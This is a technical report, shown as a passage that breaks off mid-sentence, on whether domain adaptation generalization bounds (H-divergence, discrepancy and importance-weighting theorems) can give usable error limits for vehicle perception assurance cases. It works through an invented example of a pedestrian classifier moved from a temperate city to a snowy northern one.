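# Generalization bounds under covariate and domain shift, and their use in assuring perception systems

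## The claim an assurance case needs, and the terms used

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how often a trained model will be wrong on new inputs, calculated from its errors on a sample. The classical bounds apply when the new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Domain adaptation theory, a branch of statistical learning theory, covers the case where developers train and test a model on labelled data from one distribution and then run it on data from another, for which labels are scarce or missing. Its bounds combine the model's error on the first distribution with a measure of how much the second differs from it.

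These bounds have an obvious application in vehicle perception, where a model turns camera, radar or lidar signals into a description of the surroundings. Developers collect and label images in certain cities and seasons, with certain cameras, and customers then drive elsewhere. To justify putting such a system on the road, developers write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Researchers have mostly intended their bounds to guide the design of training algorithms. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 bounds published between 2007 and 2021 and observe that very few works calculate a bound's value. Whether the bounds can also yield a figure for perception error that an assurance case can use depends first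 on what such a figure has to contain.

### The parts of a claim about perception error

A usable claim needs a definition of error, a domain, an upper limit and a confidence level. The safety case for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, has the first three. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) requires the recognition component to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to keep false detections to at most 0.1% per image within 80 metres. Both limits apply to objects that the radar places less than four seconds from a collision. The domain is deliberately small: rural single-lane roads in clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. The requirements as listed have no confidence level, so a 6% miss rate would meet the 7% limit whether the test contained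 100 pedestrians or 100,000, even though six misses among 100 are compatible with a true rate above 11%.

For the definition of error, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the probability of misclassification per random input. They write it as an integral over all possible inputs *x*:

pmi = ∫ 1[the model misclassifies *x*] · Op(*x*) d*x*

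The bracket equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Op(*x*) is the probability density of *x* in use. The same model can therefore have different error probabilities under different Op. The safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which traces hazards back to failures of single components, determines how small the error probability has to be.

A single overall error rate can mislead when some errors have worse consequences than others. If a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path in 1% of scenes, a classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" is wrong only 1% of the time. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied the related case of a safety monitor whose records count failures without separating false alarms from misses. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic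 conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. An assurance case should set separate limits for misses and false alarms. The statistics below work the same way for each.

The confidence level accounts only for random variation in the test sample. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. Subjective logic splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and the uncertainty here is only 0.0008 because the sample is large. The paper then adds uncertainty to allow for factors such as insufficient knowledge of the dataset's quality. This is justified because a test of the same size in the wrong city would have produced the same 0.0008. Domain adaptation bounds are one way to calculate part of the added uncertainty from data.

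### A running example

This report uses an invented case with fixed numbers so that the methods can be compared. A vehicle carries a frozen classifier, meaning that its parameters don't change after the test. For each camera scene, the classifier decides whether a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path, and a wrong answer in either direction is an error. The developers have tested the classifier in a temperate city and want to sell the vehicle in a northern city, for use in winter.

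| | Temperate city (source) | Northern city in winter (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled scenes | 10,000, with 50 errors (0.50%) | none |
| Scenes in snow | 200 of the labelled scenes, with 4 errors (2.0%) | 30% of all scenes, errors unknown |
| Scenes without snow | 9,800 of the labelled scenes, with 46 errors (0.47%) | 70% of all scenes, errors unknown |
| Unlabelled scenes | 100,000 | 100,000 |

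The *source domain* is the distribution from which the labelled training and test data came, here the street scenes of the temperate city. The *target domain* is the distribution from which the classifier's inputs come in operation, here the winter scenes of the northern city. The *source error* is the probability that the classifier is wrong on a random scene from the source domain, and the *target error* is the same probability for the target domain. The developers want to claim with 95% confidence that the target error is below 1%.

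For simplicity, the labelled scenes in the example are independent of each other. Consecutive video frames resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent scenes.

### What the source test establishes

If every scene is an independent trial with the same unknown probability of error, the number of errors in *n* scenes follows a binomial distribution. Suppose a test of *n* scenes gives *k* errors. The 95% upper limit *U* is the error probability at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with a probability of exactly 5%:

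Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *U*^*i* · (1 − *U*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* scenes out of *n*. If the true rate were higher than *U*, the chance of a count of *k* or lower would have been less than 5%. A developer who uses this procedure in many tests will therefore state a limit below the true rate in at most 5% of them.

With 50 errors in 10,000 scenes, *U* is about 0.63%, so the source error is below 1%. The 200 snowy scenes alone give a much weaker result. Four errors is a rate of 2%, and the same equation gives an upper limit of about 4.5%.

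### Why the figure does not carry over to the target

The limit of 0.63% applies to the temperate city, where 2% of scenes are snowy. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows with a simple example how much the mix in a test matters. A classifier recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester takes 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another takes 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. At the ratio Wiesbrock gives for Germany, about three dogs to every four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but testing more images in the same proportions would only have reduced their uncertainty around figures that are wrong for Germany.

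The *operating profile* is how often each condition occurs in use. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as places, weather, light, speeds and sensors, in which the designers intend the system to work. An ODD that includes snow fits both cities in the example, although snow is fifteen times as frequent in one as in the other. In practice, the description of an ODD can include the operating profile. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD by its parameters, their admissible ranges and, when relevant, how often the values occur. It also shows how developers can avoid the difficulty by narrowing the ODD. Its take-off example has too little data for altitudes below sea level, so the model is restricted to sea level and above. Road developers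 could exclude snow in the same way, but their product would then be unsuitable for northern winters.

Suppose they keep snow in, and the classifier's error in snow and its error without snow are the same in both cities. The target error would then be 0.30 × 2.0% + 0.70 × 0.47%, or about 0.93%, and the claim would be barely true. It would become false if the error in snow exceeded 2.24%, and the 200 snowy scenes cannot rule out an error in snow of 4.5%.

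The "if" condition may also not hold. Snow in the temperate city may be a thin morning cover, while the northern city has drifts, low sun and dirty spray on the lens. Wiesbrock addresses this kind of worry with a uniformity hypothesis, under which testers should keep dividing the ODD into finer classes until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources.

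In domain adaptation theory, two domains differ by *covariate shift* when their inputs follow different distributions but each input has the same label distribution in both. For example, snow being more frequent in one city than another is covariate shift if a given image of a snowy street is equally likely to show a pedestrian in the path in either city. Engineers use the term more loosely. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists snow, fog and night under covariate shift, but uses a separate heading, semantic shift, for a pedestrian detector trained in summer that then encounters people in winter clothes. Under the theorems' definition, both kinds of change are covariate shift if the label distribution for each image stays the same.

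Under *concept shift*, the label distribution for a given input differs between the domains. A dark upright shape in a grainy night image might usually be a litter bin in one city and a person in the other. Different labelling rules can have the same effect, for instance if one team counts somebody pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and the other does not.

*Overlap* means that every kind of input that can occur in the target domain can also occur in the source domain. In the example, snow meets this condition, though it is rare in the source city. Pedestrians on kicksleds, which are fairly common on some northern pavements, may never appear in the temperate city. If they do not, no treatment of the source data can show how the classifier handles them.

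Breitholtz and Johansson write the two favourable conditions as follows, with S for the source and T for the target:

- covariate shift: P_T(*y* | *x*) = P_S(*y* | *x*) for every input *x* and label *y*, while P_T(*x*) and P_S(*x*) differ
- overlap: P_S(*x*) > 0 wherever P_T(*x*) > 0

They call these strong assumptions and add that covariate shift "cannot be verified statistically". The developers in the running example cannot verify it because they have no target labels to compare with the source labels.

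### The cost of a labelled target test

The developers could label some of their 100,000 target scenes. When a test of *n* scenes produces no error, the binomial equation reduces to (1 − *U*)^*n* = 0.05. For a limit of 1%, 0.99^*n* must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least 299. An error-free test on 299 labelled target scenes, drawn at random, would therefore establish the claim with no assumption about how the two cities are related.

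For other test sizes, the upper limit after *n* trials without an event is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a standard tool in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it to set an upper limit on the estimated risk of a side effect that no trial participant has shown.

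The smallest possible test uses 299 scenes and allows no errors. Allowing one error requires 473 scenes, and allowing two requires 628. The developers have to fix the size beforehand, because stopping early when the results happen to be good would invalidate the 5%. If the true target error were 0.5%, the system would have only a 22% chance of passing the 299-scene test, and the developers would need about 2,000 scenes for an 80% chance. At the 0.93% calculated above, the chance of passing with 299 scenes would drop to 6%, and an 80% chance would take roughly 117,000 labelled scenes, more than the developers have collected.

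The number of error-free scenes needed is inversely proportional to the error rate being claimed. Establishing an error rate below one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million independent target scenes without an error. At one independent scene per minute, that is 5.7 years of continuous driving. Salako and Muhammad use a stricter requirement for their safety monitor, about one failure in ten billion classifications, though only as an illustration. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would take some 27 billion classifications without a failure.

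Labels can be hard to obtain even where scenes are plentiful. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor has made the vehicle brake, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle had not braked.

At the 1% level, the alternative to a theoretical bound is labelling a few hundred or a few thousand images, and for a single city most developers would do better to label them. A bound becomes more attractive when a fleet moves into dozens of towns and sends back unlabelled images from all of them, because each town would otherwise need a separate labelled test.

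### Four tests for a bound

Some theorems bound the target error by adding a distance between the domains to the source error. One such distance is the H-divergence, which compares the probabilities, in the two domains, of regions marked out by a classifier. Other theorems multiply the error on each source example by an importance weight, which is the target probability density of the input divided by its source density. Four questions apply to all these methods. The labelled target test has a satisfactory answer to all four, but it has the drawback given above.

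1. Can the developers compute each term? They have labelled source scenes and unlabelled target scenes. A term that depends on target labels is out of reach, and so is one that would require a search through every function a large neural network can represent.

2. Can they check the assumptions? They can look for overlap, at least roughly, by comparing unlabelled images from the two cities. Covariate shift they would have to defend by argument, for example from how the cameras work and how the labelling team applied its rules.

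3. Is the figure tight enough? An upper bound on error is *vacuous* if it is no better than what is known without data. A guarantee that the classifier misjudges at most 130% of scenes in the northern city is vacuous, and so is one of 100%. A bound of 12% is informative in the mathematical sense and still useless for a claim of 1%.

4. Does the figure hold for the model actually deployed? Some bounds for neural networks concern the average error of networks whose parameters come from a random draw, whereas the vehicle carries one particular network. A figure can also go out of date, because a software update that changes the parameters produces a different classifier, with a target error of its own.

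The first and third questions follow Breitholtz and Johansson, who judge a bound by whether each term can be estimated from the observed data, whether the bound is tractable to compute for real datasets and models, and how loose it is. The second and fourth are included because an assessor who signs off an assurance case has to defend its assumptions as well as its numbers, and has to do so for one specific version of the software.

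## Theorems that add a distance between domains

The most direct way to bound a model's error in a new city is to take its error in the source city and add a penalty for how much the two cities differ. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove a simple bound of this kind and a second whose penalty developers can estimate from unlabelled images. Most later additive bounds are variants of the second.

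### Total variation

Let *h* be the classifier, with source error ε_S(*h*) and target error ε_T(*h*). Let *f*_S(*x*) be the probability that input *x* has the label "pedestrian" in the source domain, and *f*_T(*x*) the corresponding probability in the target domain. Under covariate shift, *f*_S and *f*_T are identical.

The simple bound measures the difference between the domains by the L1 or variation divergence:

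d₁(S, T) = 2 · sup |Pr_S[B] − Pr_T[B]|, over all regions B

A region is any set of inputs to which both domains assign a probability, and the supremum (sup) is the smallest number that none of the differences exceeds. In the running example, taking the snowy scenes as B gives a difference of 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, so d₁ is at least 0.56. Theorem 1 of the paper is then:

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + d₁(S, T) + min{E_S|*f*_S − *f*_T|, E_T|*f*_S − *f*_T|}

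E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. The proof gets from the source error to the target error in two steps. The first keeps the source images but labels them by the target rule, which changes the error by at most E_S|*f*_S − *f*_T|. The second replaces the source images with target images, which changes the error by at most d₁, the total difference between the two densities. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the version with E_T. The bound is looser than necessary, because replacing the images can change an error probability by at most the largest difference between any region's source and target probabilities, which is d₁/2.

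Under covariate shift the label term is zero, so the target error is at most the source error plus d₁/2, neither of which depends on target labels. But nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, which is the first reason Ben-David and colleagues give for replacing it. For example, no two camera images are exactly alike, so the region made up of exactly the 100,000 sampled northern images contains all of the northern sample and none of the temperate one. The sample estimate of d₁ is therefore 2, its maximum, and it would also be 2 for two samples from the same city.

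Their second reason is that d₁ covers every region, including many unrelated to the classifier's errors. For example, lettering on shop signs may reveal the city in almost every image without affecting how well the classifier finds pedestrians. The lettering would still push d₁/2 towards 1 and make the bound vacuous.

### H-divergence and the domain classifier

Both problems become smaller if the supremum covers only the regions that a limited class of classifiers can mark out. Let H be such a class, for instance all the classifiers that one network architecture can represent with different parameters. Each member *g* of H marks out the region where its output is 1. The *H-divergence* is twice the largest difference in probability that the two domains give to such a region:

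d_H(S, T) = 2 · sup |Pr_S[*g*(*x*) = 1] − Pr_T[*g*(*x*) = 1]|, over all *g* in H

It lies between 0 and 2 and is never larger than d₁. Developers can estimate it from samples if H has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that members of H can label in every possible combination. A rule of the form "brightness above *z*" has a VC dimension of 1, because no *z* selects the darker of two images and leaves out the brighter one. A linear classifier on *n* features has a VC dimension of *n* + 1. When the dimension is finite, the frequencies in a large enough sample are close to the true probabilities for all regions in the class at once, so the trick with the 100,000 northern images no longer works.

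To compute the H-divergence, developers can train a *domain classifier*, a model that tells source inputs from target inputs. Suppose they have equally many unlabelled scenes from each city, and the domain classifier answers "northern" for a share *a* of the northern scenes and a share *b* of the temperate ones. Its error on the pooled scenes is

err = ½ · [(1 − *a*) + *b*]

so *a* − *b* = 1 − 2·err. The difference *a* − *b* is exactly the difference in probability that the definition compares, and the best domain classifier in H makes it as large as possible. In the samples, therefore:

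d_H = 2 · (1 − 2·err), with err the lowest error of any domain classifier in H

The formula gives 0 for a domain classifier that can only guess, and so is wrong half the time, and 2 for a perfect one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used it in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) under the older name A-distance. Researchers call the value computed from a trained domain classifier the proxy A-distance.

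### Disagreement regions and the joint error

A bound on target error needs the probability of the region where the classifier is wrong, which is the region where it disagrees with the true labels. The true labels in the northern city are unknown, so the proof uses another classifier in their place. The region where two classifiers disagree is often not one that a single member of H marks out. For example, two brightness thresholds disagree on a band of medium brightness, and no single threshold marks out a band. The 2006 theorem applied the H-divergence to disagreement regions all the same. In 2010 the authors defined the divergence over the disagreement regions themselves. This is the *HΔH-divergence*:

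d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · sup |Pr_S[*g*(*x*) ≠ *g*′(*x*)] − Pr_T[*g*(*x*) ≠ *g*′(*x*)]|, over all pairs *g*, *g*′ in H

The stand-in for the true labels is the ideal joint classifier *h*\*, the member of H with the smallest sum of source and target error. That sum is the *joint error*:

λ = ε_S(*h*\*) + ε_T(*h*\*)

Nobody has to find *h*\* for the proof to work. It only has to exist.

### The proof of the second bound

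ε_S(*h*, *h*\*) is the probability that *h* and *h*\* disagree on a source input, and ε_T(*h*, *h*\*) is the same probability on a target input. The proof relies on a triangle inequality. If *h* is wrong about a scene, then either *h*\* is also wrong about it or the two disagree. The argument then takes four steps.

1. In the target domain, the triangle inequality gives ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_T(*h*\*) + ε_T(*h*, *h*\*).
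2. Both classifiers belong to H, so their rates of disagreement in the two domains differ by at most half the HΔH-divergence: ε_T(*h*, *h*\*) ≤ ε_S(*h*, *h*\*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).
3. In the source domain, *h* and *h*\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong: ε_S(*h*, *h*\*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ε_S(*h*\*).
4. Substituting and collecting the two errors of *h*\* gives

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

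It remains to replace the true divergence with its estimate from *m* unlabelled inputs per domain. Ben-David and colleagues take the VC dimension of the disagreement regions to be at most twice the VC dimension *d* of H. Their Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every *h* in H at once,

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4·√[(2*d* · ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*] + λ

where d̂_HΔH is the divergence between the two samples. The factor 4 in the sampling term looks like an oversight. The paper's own lemma gives 4 for the full divergence, and the theorem uses half of it, so 2 should be enough.

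### What the terms mean for a perception model

The source error comes from the labelled test in the temperate city. Two networks of the chosen architecture may disagree more often in one city than in the other, and half the HΔH-divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs of these networks. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled images alone, but the pairs include networks that nobody would deploy. The sampling term covers the chance that the collected images don't represent their cities.

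The joint error λ measures how well any one network could do in both cities. Suppose the two labelling teams disagree about people pushing bicycles, and such scenes make up 1% of the total in each city and look alike in both. Every classifier is then wrong about each of these scenes in one city or the other, so λ is at least 1%. Even without concept shift, λ can be too large for the claim. If the best network for both cities were wrong on 0.25% of scenes in each, λ would be 0.5%. A source error of 0.5% would then bring the bound to 1%, even with no divergence.

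Developers cannot measure λ without target labels, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge. They add that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their own experiments on product reviews, they judge λ small enough to ignore because a classifier that gave positive weight to all positive words and negative weight to all negative ones would work for any product. A similar argument for pedestrians is plausible, since people look much the same in both cities. That argument might justify the opinion that λ is small, but developers could hardly use it to tell a λ of 0.2% from one of 0.6%, and the claim depends on that difference. The impossibility theorems in a later section prove that λ cannot be left out either.

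### Why an imperfect domain classifier gives too small a value

Each divergence is a supremum, so any particular domain classifier gives a value at or below it. If developers train the domain classifier badly, they will measure a high error, underestimate the divergence and calculate a bound that is too low. In the running example, they might stop training so early that the domain classifier is wrong on 49.8% of scenes. Half the divergence would then appear to be 0.004, and adding the source error would give 0.9%, below the claimed 1%. With better training, the same architecture might be wrong on only 5%.

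More effort doesn't remove the difficulty, because nobody can generally confirm that a domain classifier is the best in its class. Even for linear classifiers, approximating the lowest achievable error on arbitrary distributions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Ben-David and colleagues therefore trained their domain classifier on a smoother substitute for the error, and they warned in 2006 that the result does not provide a valid upper bound on the target error. In the 2010 paper, the estimate can also be too low because the domain classifier approximates the H-divergence, which is no larger than the HΔH-divergence that the theorem requires.

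A low domain-classifier error therefore proves to an assessor that the divergence is large and that the theorem cannot support the claim, but a high error is inconclusive, because the cities could be alike or the classifier could be poorly trained.

### The running example

Suppose the developers train a domain classifier on their 100,000 unlabelled scenes from each city, and it is wrong on 5% of them. Then half the HΔH-divergence is at least 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, provided that the scenes the classifier labels "northern" are exactly the ones on which some two members of H disagree. This condition holds, for example, if H contains both the domain classifier and the classifier that always answers 0.

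For the sampling term, take a VC dimension of 10, which is the dimension of a linear classifier on nine features. With *m* = 100,000 and δ = 0.05:

4·√[(20 · ln(200,000) + ln(40)) / 100,000] = 4·√[(244.1 + 3.7) / 100,000] ≈ 0.20

With a factor of 2 in place of 4, the term is about 0.10.

| Term | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.5% (95% upper limit 0.63%) | 10,000 labelled scenes |
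| Half the HΔH-divergence | at least 90% | domain classifier wrong on 5% of scenes |
| Sampling term | 20% (10% with the smaller factor) | 100,000 unlabelled scenes per city |
| Joint error λ | unknown | would need target labels |
| Bound on target error | at least 110.5% (100.5%) plus λ | |

The bound is vacuous with either factor. The sum of the source error and half the divergence stays within 1% only if half the divergence is at most 0.005. The best domain classifier in the class would then be wrong on at least 49.75% of scenes, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the developers use the upper limit of 0.63% for the source error, this minimum rises to about 49.8%. Neither calculation includes an allowance for λ or sampling error.

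More data would shrink only the sampling term. Reducing it to half a percentage point would take roughly 260 million unlabelled scenes per city, or 60 million with the smaller factor. The term is much larger for a larger class of classifiers. The linear classifiers in the 2010 experiments used 1,600 features and had a VC dimension of 1,601, for which the printed formula gives a sampling term of about 250% at 100,000 scenes per city.

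The bound is also loose when the cities differ only in how often it snows, which makes them harder for a domain classifier to tell apart. A classifier that can recognize only snow is wrong on 2% of temperate scenes and 70% of northern ones, or 36% overall, which gives a half-divergence of 0.28. The bound is then at least 28.5%, about thirty times the 0.93% calculated earlier for this case. The theorem uses only the total source error, so the bound has to cover the case where the errors are concentrated in snow, even though the developers have measured the error in snow separately.

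### Later versions

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the approach to other measures of error. The average loss of one classifier in H relative to another can differ between the two domains, and the paper's *discrepancy distance* is the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers in H. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, it equals half the HΔH-divergence, so it is still at least 0.9 in the running example. With a suitable loss, it also applies to models that output a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an upper bound on the discrepancy in terms of the L1 distance, which holds whenever the loss is bounded.

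Mansour and colleagues also replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random labels on the actual sample. Because it depends on the data, it can give a smaller sampling term. But their formula still has a part that depends only on sample size and confidence. For 100,000 scenes per city, this part is about 2.8% at 95% confidence, nearly three times the error rate the developers want to claim.

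Their bound also divides up the unknown part differently. Let *h*_S\* be the member of H with the lowest source error and *h*_T\* the one with the lowest target error. Then:

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_T(*h*_T\*) + ε_S(*h*, *h*_S\*) + disc(S, T) + ε_S(*h*_S\*, *h*_T\*)

When one classifier is best in both domains, this bound avoids a sum of three errors that appears in the earlier one. In general, either bound can be smaller. Mohri's lecture slides, which have the same title as the paper, *Domain Adaptation*, give a tighter form that allows any pair of classifiers in place of the two best ones. All these forms still include the target error of at least one classifier, which can't be measured without target labels. This term disappears only if H contains a classifier that is always right in the target domain. In that case, under covariate shift, the source and target errors differ by at most the discrepancy.

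The frozen classifier in the running example suggests another improvement. In the proof, one of the two disagreeing classifiers is always the one under assessment, so a supremum over all pairs is unnecessary. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, fix *h* and search only over the other classifier:

d_{h,H}(S, T) = sup {Pr_T[*g*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)] − Pr_S[*g*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)]}, over all *g* in H

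This quantity is the disparity discrepancy. It is at most half the HΔH-divergence, and it is defined for the classifier deployed on the vehicle. If H is flexible, however, it may be just as large. For example, an altered classifier could reverse the deployed classifier's answer on every scene that the domain classifier labels northern. If the domain classifier is wrong on 5% of scenes in each city, the altered classifier disagrees with the deployed one on 95% of northern scenes and 5% of temperate ones. The discrepancy is again at least 0.9 if H contains the altered classifier. The critic method, described in a later section, trains a second model to produce this kind of disagreement.

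Zhang and colleagues then adapt the measure to networks that output a score for each class. The margin of an answer is half the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other. Their margin loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer whose margin is at least ρ, and between 0 and 1 for a correct answer with a smaller margin. A larger ρ reduces the terms for the complexity of the hypothesis class, but it raises the measured source term because correct answers with small margins count as partial errors. The bound still contains λ, now calculated with the margin loss. Zhang and colleagues observe that λ can be small if the hypothesis class is rich enough, though a richer class also contains more classifiers that could produce a large discrepancy.

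Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, generalize the distance again. An f-divergence averages a convex function φ of the ratio between the two densities, with φ(1) = 0, and different choices of φ give the total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and others. The paper's restricted version is

sup |E_S[ℓ(*h*, *g*)] − E_T[φ\*(ℓ(*h*, *g*))]|, over all *g* in H

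where ℓ is 1 if *h* and *g* disagree and 0 otherwise, and φ\* is a second function derived from φ. Because φ(1) = 0, φ\*(*t*) is never smaller than *t*. The result is therefore at least as large as the disparity discrepancy for the same class, and no choice of φ can bring the figure in the running example below 0.9. The benefit is in training. With the Pearson χ² divergence, the authors' method outperformed earlier ones on their benchmarks. Their bound keeps the joint error, which they assume to be negligible, and they remark that modern methods commonly make this assumption, sometimes without saying so.

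Other methods use distances that need no search over classifiers. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of smooth functions in the two domains, and developers can calculate it from the similarities between pairs of inputs. A bound based on either distance needs an additional assumption, such as that the loss changes gradually with the input. A loss that counts right and wrong answers violates this assumption because it jumps at the classifier's decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues list both distances among those that algorithms use widely even though they differ from the divergences in the classification theorems. Changing the distance also does not remove the dependence on target labels, because all of these distances compare only inputs.

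Restricting the comparison to part of the hypothesis class could tighten the divergence, but according to *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023), such local discrepancies cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation, where target labels are missing.

In *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, Vural and Karaca (2025) examine how much data a network needs to learn to map both domains into a common space and classify inputs there, using many source labels and few target labels. For methods based on MMD and for adversarial methods, they prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed. The bound grows with the square of the network's depth and width, so doubling the width quadruples it. The analysis also suggests weighting the target loss in proportion to the square root of the number of labelled target samples. These results could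 help a team plan the training of a new network for the northern city, but they are growth rates, and the developers in the running example need a numerical limit for a classifier they have already trained.

### What the theory was built to do

These bounds were not proposed as a way to produce figures for assurance cases, and should be judged with that in mind. Ben-David and colleagues explain that because they assume no specific relationship between the two domains, their bounds must be "relative to the error of some benchmark predictor rather than absolute". The benchmark is the ideal joint classifier. A relative bound can help in choosing between training methods, because a term that is the same for all of them does not affect the choice.

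The 2006 experiments illustrate this use. The task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in biomedical abstracts, with labelled training text only from the *Wall Street Journal*. Ben-David and colleagues compared three ways of representing a word and its context:

| Representation | Training loss on source | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
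| Random projections | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning groups words from the two domains by how they occur alongside words common to both. It had a low training loss, a low distance and the lowest target error, as the theory would suggest. With the original features, the distance was 1.796, which means the domain classifier was wrong on 5.1% of inputs, almost the same rate as in the running example. The tagger was still right about three-quarters of the time, so target error can be moderate even when the distance is near its maximum.

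In the same table, however, ranking representations by the sum of training loss and distance would put random projections ahead of the original features, although random projections had more than twice the target error. The likely reason is that the sum leaves out the joint error λ, which differs between representations. Random projections discard information, so no classifier that uses them does well in either domain.

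The 2010 paper used the product reviews to examine how much weight training should give to a few labelled target examples and how much to plentiful source examples. Its simplified bound ignores λ and some of the sampling terms, and uses the domain classifier's value for the divergence. Classifiers for clothing reviews were trained with different weights, and in each case the weight that minimized the simplified bound also gave a low test error. The theory also predicts that source data no longer help beyond a certain number of labelled target examples, which is about 3,130 for a VC dimension of 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715. According to the paper, the bound's curves are not numerical proxies for the true error. For two of the source domains, the distance alone was well above one half.

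In the running example, developers choosing among several northern cities could use domain classifiers in a similar way, ranking the cities by distance and labelling scenes from the most distant first. They could rank the cities without knowing the true divergences, provided the classifiers underestimate them by similar enough amounts to preserve the order. The ranking would help only if distance predicts loss of accuracy, which developers would have to check with field measurements.

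## Theorems that reweight source errors

The developers have records of which scenes the classifier got wrong, but the distance theorems do not use them. Snowy scenes are fifteen times as common in the northern city, so the developers could count each recorded error in snow fifteen times. Theorems on importance weighting establish when such a count gives the target error and how far off it can be.

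### The weighting identity

Let the loss ℓ(*x*) be the probability that the classifier is wrong about input *x*. Under covariate shift, ℓ(*x*) is the same in both domains. With the importance weight written as *w*(*x*) = P_T(*x*) / P_S(*x*):

ε_T(*h*) = ∫ P_T(*x*) · ℓ(*x*) d*x* = ∫ P_S(*x*) · *w*(*x*) · ℓ(*x*) d*x* = E_S[*w*(*x*) · ℓ(*x*)]

The target error is therefore the source average of weight times loss. The middle step multiplies and divides by P_S(*x*), so it requires overlap, meaning that P_S(*x*) is positive for every target input. Without overlap, the source average would leave out every error on target inputs where P_S(*x*) is zero and would be too low.

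With *n* labelled source scenes, developers can estimate the average by adding up the weights of the scenes with errors:

ε̂_w = (1/*n*) · Σ *w*(*x*_i), over the scenes *i* that the classifier got wrong

The expected value of this estimate is ε_T. The identity contains no joint error λ or supremum over classifiers, and it applies to the deployed classifier itself. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) used such weights to correct how statistical models are fitted. Breitholtz and Johansson list 25 bounds. When covariate shift and overlap hold, only three of them have no term that requires target labels, and two of those three use density ratios.

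The identity also gives a very simple bound. Let *M* be the largest weight. Replacing every weight by *M* can only increase the average, so

ε_T(*h*) ≤ *M* · ε_S(*h*)

If the two cities differ only in how often it snows, *M* is 15. With the upper limit of 0.63% for the source error, the target error is at most about 9.5%. This is lower than the bound of at least 28.5% from the distance theorem for the same difference, but still far above 1%. The bound allows for every source error occurring in snow, although only 4 of the 50 errors in the test records did.

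### Weights on one recorded condition

The developers don't know the probability density of a camera image in either city, but they do know how often it snows. They can therefore calculate weights for the recorded condition alone:

- snow: 0.30 / 0.02 = 15
- no snow: 0.70 / 0.98 ≈ 0.71

The weighted estimate is (15 × 4 + 0.714 × 46) / 10,000, or 0.93%, which matches the earlier calculation from the two error rates. Reliability engineers similarly weight test results by an operating profile.

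As before, the figure depends on the assumption that the classifier's error in snow is the same in both cities, as is its error without snow. Covariate shift alone does not guarantee this, because northern snow could contain more of the difficult images. The developers can check for such differences by training a domain classifier on snowy scenes only. If the domain classifier separates the cities easily, their snowy scenes differ in some way, though perhaps not in a way that affects pedestrian detection.

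For an upper limit, the developers can calculate one exact binomial limit for each condition and allow each a 2.5% chance of being too low. Four errors in 200 snowy scenes then give 5.04%, and 46 errors in 9,800 other scenes give 0.63%. With at least 95% confidence, both limits hold, and the target error is at most

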